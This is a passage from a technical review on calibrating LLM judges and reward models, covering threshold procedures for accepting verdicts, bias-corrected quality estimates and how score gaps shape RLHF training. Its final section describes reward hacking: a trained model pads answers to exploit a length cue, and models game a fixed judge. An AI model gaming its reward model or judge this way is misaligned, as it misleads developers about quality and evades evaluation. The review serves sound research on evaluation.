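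None of these studies fitted a correction on people's preferences between texts in one domain and tested it on people's preferences in another. A team can run this test on its own scorer with about 200 freshly labelled pairs from the new domain. The team splits the pairs into five parts, keeping pairs with the same prompt together, then fits a new temperature on four parts and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set. On the held-out pairs, it compares the Brier scores of the new temperature, the raw confidence, the old correction, and a constant equal to the agreement rate in the four fitting parts. If the old correction does worse than the raw confidence, the team should stop using it. If nothing beats the constant, the test has not shown that the scorer's confidence helps separate safe verdicts from doubtful ones in that domain, and a better-fitting curve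 of the same kind is unlikely to change that.

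## Whether better calibration leads to better decisions and better training

A team can use a scorer's confidence to decide which doubtful verdicts people should check, to estimate a system's quality from a few human labels, or to train a language model. Researchers have tested the first use against real human votes, but the effect of calibration on training is still mostly conjecture.

### Choosing which verdicts to accept

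In selective acceptance, a scorer's verdict stands if the scorer's confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise, a person judges the case. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) choose the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a target rate.

1. People label a few hundred cases from the same source as the cases the judge will face.
2. The tester starts with a very high threshold and counts how many accepted verdicts people disagree with.
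3. The tester calculates a cautious upper limit on the true disagreement rate. If the true rate were above this limit, so few disagreements would turn up less than 10% of the time.
4. The tester lowers the threshold step by step and stops just before the limit first exceeds the disagreement the team will tolerate.

The resulting threshold meets the target in at least 90% of the labelled samples a tester might draw. For example, suppose the team wants 70% agreement from the scorer with 200 verdicts at each of five confidence levels.

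| Accepted confidences | Verdicts | Observed agreement | Cautious lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 79% | 75% |
| 85% and above | 400 | 75% | 72% |
| 75% and above | 600 | 72% | 69% |

The procedure stops at a confidence of 85% and accepts 40% of the verdicts. It uses only the order of the confidences, so it works even though the scorer is overconfident by about 15 points on the accepted verdicts. Rescaling the confidences with a temperature of 2 would lower the threshold from 85% to 70%, but the procedure would accept the same 400 verdicts. If the scorer instead gave every pair a confidence of 65%, its overall rate of agreement with humans, it would have no calibration error, but the procedure would accept none of its verdicts.

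The guarantee requires the labelled cases and the new cases to be independent draws from the same population. It also covers only the average agreement over all accepted verdicts. In the example, people agree with 79% of the verdicts at 95% confidence but only 71% of those at 85%. Agreement on one subject could also fall well below the target if higher agreement on another offsets it.

Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on Reddit summaries, where the label was the majority choice of several annotators, and on Chatbot Arena conversations, which had one vote per pair. To save money, they had Mistral-7B judge each pair first, and passed the pair to GPT-3.5-turbo and then GPT-4-turbo only if confidence was too low. They repeated each test 1,000 times with 500 labelled pairs.

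| Method | Summaries accepted | Runs reaching 90% agreement | Arena pairs accepted | Runs reaching 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, every verdict | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold without a safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Full procedure, three judges | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

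Setting the threshold equal to the target assumes that the judge is calibrated, and this method almost always failed on Arena pairs. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled pairs failed about half the time, because it left no margin for chance variation.

The full procedure calculated confidence by averaging the judge's probabilities across five prompts, each with five example choices. For the summaries, each prompt's examples came from a different annotator. Jung and colleagues call these prompts "simulated annotators". On a separate set of chatbot answers, the procedure cut GPT-4-turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. When the researchers replaced the example choices with random ones, ECE was still 0.113 and AUROC 0.705. Most of the gain came from averaging over several prompts with examples rather than from imitating people's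 tastes.

On Arena pairs, the full procedure, with five prompts, cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4-turbo once on every pair. A version with one prompt cost about a third less than the single GPT-4-turbo run and still accepted 60.9% of pairs, compared with 63.2% for five prompts.

The agreement target still held when the labelled pairs and the test pairs came from different chatbots. With the target set at 85%, 91% of runs met it, though the share of accepted pairs fell to 55.4%. The shift was mild because both sets came from the same platform and the same kind of voter.

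### A weaker guarantee that accepts more

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a simpler rule. For a 10% error target, each accepted verdict that matches the human label earns 0.1 points and each one that doesn't costs 0.9. The tester picks the lowest confidence threshold that leaves a balance of at least 1 point. This is equivalent to

wrong accepted verdicts ≤ 0.1 × accepted verdicts − 1

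With 500 accepted verdicts, the rule in *SCOPE* permits 49 wrong ones, while the more cautious limit that Jung and colleagues use would permit about 40. The *SCOPE* rule is looser because it aims to keep the average error over many labelled samples below 10%, rather than to keep the error below 10% in 90% of those samples. With one specialised judge on MT-Bench, the error averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so nearly half of the individual runs probably exceeded 10%.

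The proof of this average guarantee also has a gap, because it treats a new verdict as interchangeable with the labelled ones even though the rule sets its threshold to fit the labelled ones. Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of its verdicts and its confidence carries no information. Every threshold then has an error rate of 12%, so the rule should never accept anything. But in 28% of labelled samples, the ten most confident verdicts all happen to be right, which is enough for the rule to accept some verdicts. The gap mattered little in the main experiments, which used 1,000 labelled pairs and informative confidences and had an average error of 9.7–9.9%. The table gives the share of verdicts accepted.

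| Judge | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 43% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | 47% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50% | 55% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 58% | 94% |

Unlike the other two benchmarks, RewardBench mostly labels answers as better when they are verifiably so, so the near-complete acceptance there doesn't mean people would agree with 90% of these judges' verdicts on matters of taste. On JudgeBench's hard questions, Qwen2.5-14B could keep only 11% of its verdicts, and Qwen2.5-7B only 2%.

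Badshah and colleagues also tested thresholds from one benchmark on another. A threshold that held Qwen2.5-32B to 10% error on RewardBench produced 20% error on Chatbot Arena, where it accepted almost everything. A threshold set on Chatbot Arena produced only 4% error on RewardBench, but the judge accepted 71% of pairs when it could safely have accepted 98%. Like a fitted correction, a threshold needs labels from the domain where the team will use it.

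Noisy labels instead made the rule accept fewer verdicts. When Badshah and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels used to set the threshold, the share of Llama-3.1-70B's Arena verdicts that the rule accepted fell from 58% to 33%. With 10% reversed, it fell to 6%. They consider this a safe failure because the error on the unaltered test labels stayed below the target. But ordinary disagreement among people has much the same effect as reversed labels. If 20% of voters disagree with the majority on every pair, no judge can agree with single votes 90% of the time, and the rule will accept almost nothing.

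### Ordering matters more than exact probabilities

In the same experiments, the better-calibrated of two confidence measures was worse at separating verdicts that matched human votes from those that didn't. On Chatbot Arena, Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.073 but an AUROC of 0.472, slightly worse than guessing. The confidence from its token probabilities, averaged over both presentation orders, had a higher ECE of 0.112 and an AUROC of 0.736. Llama's verdicts matched about 80% of the votes overall, so a team that wanted 90% agreement needed to pick out the verdicts more likely to match, which the stated confidence couldn't do.

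Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, therefore train the ordering directly. They run the judge with many different sets of example choices and feed the resulting probabilities to a small neural network. The network learns to assign higher confidence to verdicts that people agreed with than to verdicts they disagreed with, by at least a certain margin. A wide margin separates the two groups more clearly but is harder to achieve when human labels are noisy, so the program adjusts the margin during training.

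They then used the network's confidence in the procedure from *Trust or Escalate*, with a target of 85% agreement in at least 90% of runs. The table gives results for three judges used in sequence, from Llama3-8B to GPT-OSS-120B. HH-RLHF is a collection of crowdworkers' choices between chatbot answers.

| Dataset | Accepted, simulated annotators | Runs on target | Accepted, learned ordering | Runs on target |
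|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

The learned ordering accepted more verdicts and met the target more often on all four datasets. It also used about 3,000 extra labelled examples per dataset. By its definition, five annotators with five examples each give 155 sets of examples, so scoring one verdict takes 155 runs of the judge. With a second sequence of judges that began with Mistral-7B, no method met the target in the promised 90% of runs on any dataset.

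Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidences that don't rise with human agreement. That explanation is doubtful, because the guarantee holds even when confidence orders the verdicts poorly. The procedure can end at a threshold that misses the target only if it first passes the highest such threshold on its list, and the cautious limit allows that in at most 10% of samples. A poor ordering should make the procedure stop early and accept fewer verdicts. Yet with plain token probabilities on HH-RLHF, it accepted 58.6% of verdicts and missed the target in all 1,000 runs. Chance in the test labels can explain a small shortfall but not one of that size. It seems more likely that the labelled and test pairs differed in some way, or that the program departed from the procedure.

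Exact probabilities do matter when a team sets its threshold from costs. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 10 units and a human check costs 2 and always gives the right answer. The team should accept a verdict only if its chance of being wrong is below 20%. The scorer in the example reports 85% and 95% confidence on 400 verdicts, so the team would accept them all. Their real agreement rates are 71% and 79%, so accepting them would cost an average of 2.9 or 2.1 units each, more than the 2 units for a check. A temperature of 2 lowers 85% to 70%, so the team would check those verdicts. It lowers 95% only to 81%, so the team would still accept those, although checking them would cost slightly less. A correction from the wrong domain can also raise costs, as happened in Afrin and Shihab's test with a fixed threshold.

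### What people can add to an uncertain case

A person who receives a doubtful case may not be able to settle it. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new judgements for each of 600 Arena pairs. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs that their procedure had accepted, compared with 82% on pairs it had passed over. The two responses in a passed-over pair were no more similar in length or wording than those in an accepted pair. One extra opinion is therefore a less reliable guide to the majority's view on the pairs that the procedure sends to people.

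More labels can reduce a judge's uncertainty about how people's labels split, but not the disagreement itself. Lail separates this uncertainty from the disagreement by treating the judge's prediction as equivalent to some number of human labels, which a regression estimates from past cases. On ChaosNLI, a prediction was equivalent to about five labels.

Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two pairs, one with no human labels and the other with 94, divided equally. The next label has a variance of 0.25 for both pairs. For the unlabelled pair, about 0.042 of that variance comes from not knowing the true split. For the labelled pair, only 0.0025 does, and nearly all the variance comes from real disagreement. A rule that sends the most uncertain pairs to people would rank the two equally, while Lail's method would choose the unlabelled one.

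Lail tested whether the method could separate a judge's ignorance from true unpredictability, using 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read descriptions of the dice, some vaguer than others, and predicted how often each side would come up. The method's estimate of the judge's ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with the dice's true unpredictability. The judge's stated confidence tracked its accuracy poorly, averaging 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die and 15 when a strong description let it predict almost perfectly.

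But dice are much simpler than human preferences. On ChaosNLI, the method barely beat the fewest-labels rule because the regression weighted the judge's predictions nearly equally on every item, so the method's choices depended mostly on how many labels each item already had. A team that already tracks label counts has little reason to adopt the full method until someone tests it on data where the judge is much more accurate on some subjects than on others.

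### Estimating a system's quality from a few human labels

A team may care less about single verdicts than about how good a system is overall. It can run a judge model on thousands of outputs and use a small set of human labels to remove the judge's bias:

corrected quality = judge's rate on all outputs − (judge's rate on labelled outputs − human rate on labelled outputs)

Suppose a judge marks 70% of a system's 10,000 answers as acceptable, and people label a random 200 of them. The judge accepts 144 of the 200 and people accept 128. The difference arises because the judge wrongly accepts 24 answers and wrongly rejects 8. The judge therefore overrates the system by 8 percentage points, and subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 62%.

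The 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 64%, with a standard error of 3.4 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points, which would take about 290 human labels without the judge.

This correction gives the right answer on average however badly the judge is calibrated, but calibration affects how many labels it saves. Suppose the example scorer compares two evenly matched systems and doesn't favour either. Then

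equivalent number of labels ≈ human labels × 0.25 / Brier score

With the raw scores, which have a Brier score of 0.2307, 200 human labels are as informative as about 217 labels without them. Perfect recalibration would raise that to about 229. The improvement is small because recalibration can't add information that the scores lack.

The labelled outputs must be a random sample, or the team must weight them to correct for how it chose them. Labels from selective acceptance are not a random sample, because they come mostly from cases where the judge had low confidence. If the judge overrates the system by 3 points on the 60% of cases where its verdict is accepted and by 15 points on the rest, its overall bias is 7.8 points, but a team that used only the human-checked cases would subtract 15.

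*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of accepting good and bad outputs into the estimate, and includes a version that lets those rates vary by kind of output. That version could help with the problem Fiedler found, where one judge's error rates differed sharply between two systems, but only if the chosen kinds of output capture that difference.

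### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's bias cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and 80% of the judge's verdicts on those answers are right. In the best case, the judge never accepts a wrong answer. It then accepts 60% of the answers, all of them correct, and rejects 40%, half of which are correct. The team needs no human labels for the accepted answers, but it can't tell which rejected answers are correct.

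The variance of a single human label is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 across all the answers. After the judge sorts the answers into two groups, the average variance within a group is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. With the judge, each human label is therefore worth 0.16 / 0.10 = 1.6 labels without it. If the model and the judge are both right 98% of the time, the same calculation gives 1.96. The ratio approaches 2 as accuracy rises but never reaches it.

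Dorner and colleagues also tested bias corrections in practice and found even smaller savings. The limit doesn't apply when the judge is more accurate than the model, as when a strong judge assesses a small model. In the earlier example, the judge was right on 84% of its verdicts and people accepted only 64% of the system's answers, but the plain correction still made each label worth only about 1.5 labels without it.

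### How score gaps affect training

Reward models with high benchmark accuracy don't reliably produce better language models. Gehrmann cites three studies from 2024 and 2025 that attribute this to limitations of the reward models, such as poor generalisation and reliance on superficial cues.

Average accuracy may also be the wrong summary. According to Gehrmann, Frick and colleagues found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that pessimistic measures of a reward model predicted the results of training better than its average performance did. For example, one reward model might be right 80% of the time in each of five subjects, while another is right 95% of the time in four subjects and 40% in the fifth. The second has the higher average, 84%, but training with it would mostly push a language model toward the worse answer in the fifth subject.

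The size of the score gaps matters too. Razin and colleagues proved in 2025 that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the model usually writes. With two possible answers, the basic training signal is

signal = P(A) × P(B) × (r(A) − r(B))

where P(A) and P(B) are the language model's current chances of writing each answer. If both are 50%, the small-gap scorer gives a signal of 0.125 and the large-gap scorer gives 1.25, though their rankings are identical. In this example, the badly calibrated scorer is the faster teacher. The result also means that one reward model can suit one language model and not another, because the two write different answers.

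Score gaps also affect where training ends. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original language model. If that model wrote A and B equally often, the ideal result of training is

P(A) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

With β = 1, this equals the reward model's confidence. Training with the small-gap scorer would produce a language model that writes A 62% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it, while the large-gap scorer would produce one that writes A more than 99% of the time. But a developer could also get 62% with the large-gap scorer by setting β to 10. An error that multiplies every gap by the same amount is therefore harmless if the developer tunes β anyway.

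Errors that differ between subjects are harder to fix. For example, the earlier scorer's 80% confidence meant 90% agreement on code and 60% on poems. With β = 0.5, training would push the language model to write the scorer's preferred answer 94% of the time in both subjects. With correct confidences, the model would write it 99% of the time on code and 69% on poems. Ranking accuracy wouldn't change, but users would see much less variety in the poems than their own preferences justify.

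### Whether poor calibration explains the weak link

Gehrmann suggests that neglecting calibration may be partly why reward models' benchmark scores only weakly predict the quality of the language models trained with them. He argues that some training methods learn from the difference between two answers' scores, while benchmarks mostly check which answer scores highest. This is plausible for reinforcement learning, where larger score differences change the language model more. Gehrmann didn't test the idea, and although *RewardUQ* and Thies and colleagues measured reward models' calibration, they didn't relate it to the quality of language models trained on those reward models' scores.

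His main example, direct preference optimization (DPO), is less convincing. DPO trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The score difference in its formula comes from that model's probabilities, not from a separate reward model. If a developer uses a reward model to label the pairs, only its choice of the better answer enters the training data. The small-gap and large-gap scorers would produce identical data, so in standard DPO the reward model's calibration can't affect the outcome.

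Some reinforcement learning methods also discard much of the information in the gaps between scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, commonly divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. With two answers, a gap of 0.01 then has the same effect as a gap of 5, so training ignores how confident the reward model was about that prompt. Better calibration could help here only if the developer also changed the method.

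A direct test would start with one reward model and make a second version by fitting a separate temperature for each subject. The developer would train a language model with each version, tune β separately for both, and have people compare the results without knowing which was which. The two versions would rank every pair of answers to the same prompt identically, so any consistent difference would come from the size of the gaps between scores.

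### Calibration doesn't prevent gaming

A reward model's calibration can depend on a cue that stops working once a language model learns to exploit it. Suppose people prefer the longer of two ordinary answers 60% of the time, because careful answers tend to be longer. A reward model that favors the longer answer with 60% confidence is calibrated. A language model trained on its scores then learns to pad its answers, and people prefer the padded version only 40% of the time. The reward model still favors the longer answer with 60% confidence, so it is now overconfident by 20 points.

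A scorer that ignored length would predict human choices among the original answers less well, but it wouldn't reward padding. A good training target may therefore have to ignore a cue that helps predict those choices, whereas a calibration test encourages using it. Fitting a temperature wouldn't help, because the scorer would still give longer answers higher scores.

The same problem affects selective acceptance. Badshah and colleagues warn that optimising against a fixed judge encourages systems to game it, and that strategic behaviour by models can weaken the guarantee their method provides. Training against the judge also shifts the model's answers away from those the team used to set the threshold. A team that trains on a judge's verdicts therefore needs fresh human labels on the trained model's outputs before it relies on the old threshold again.
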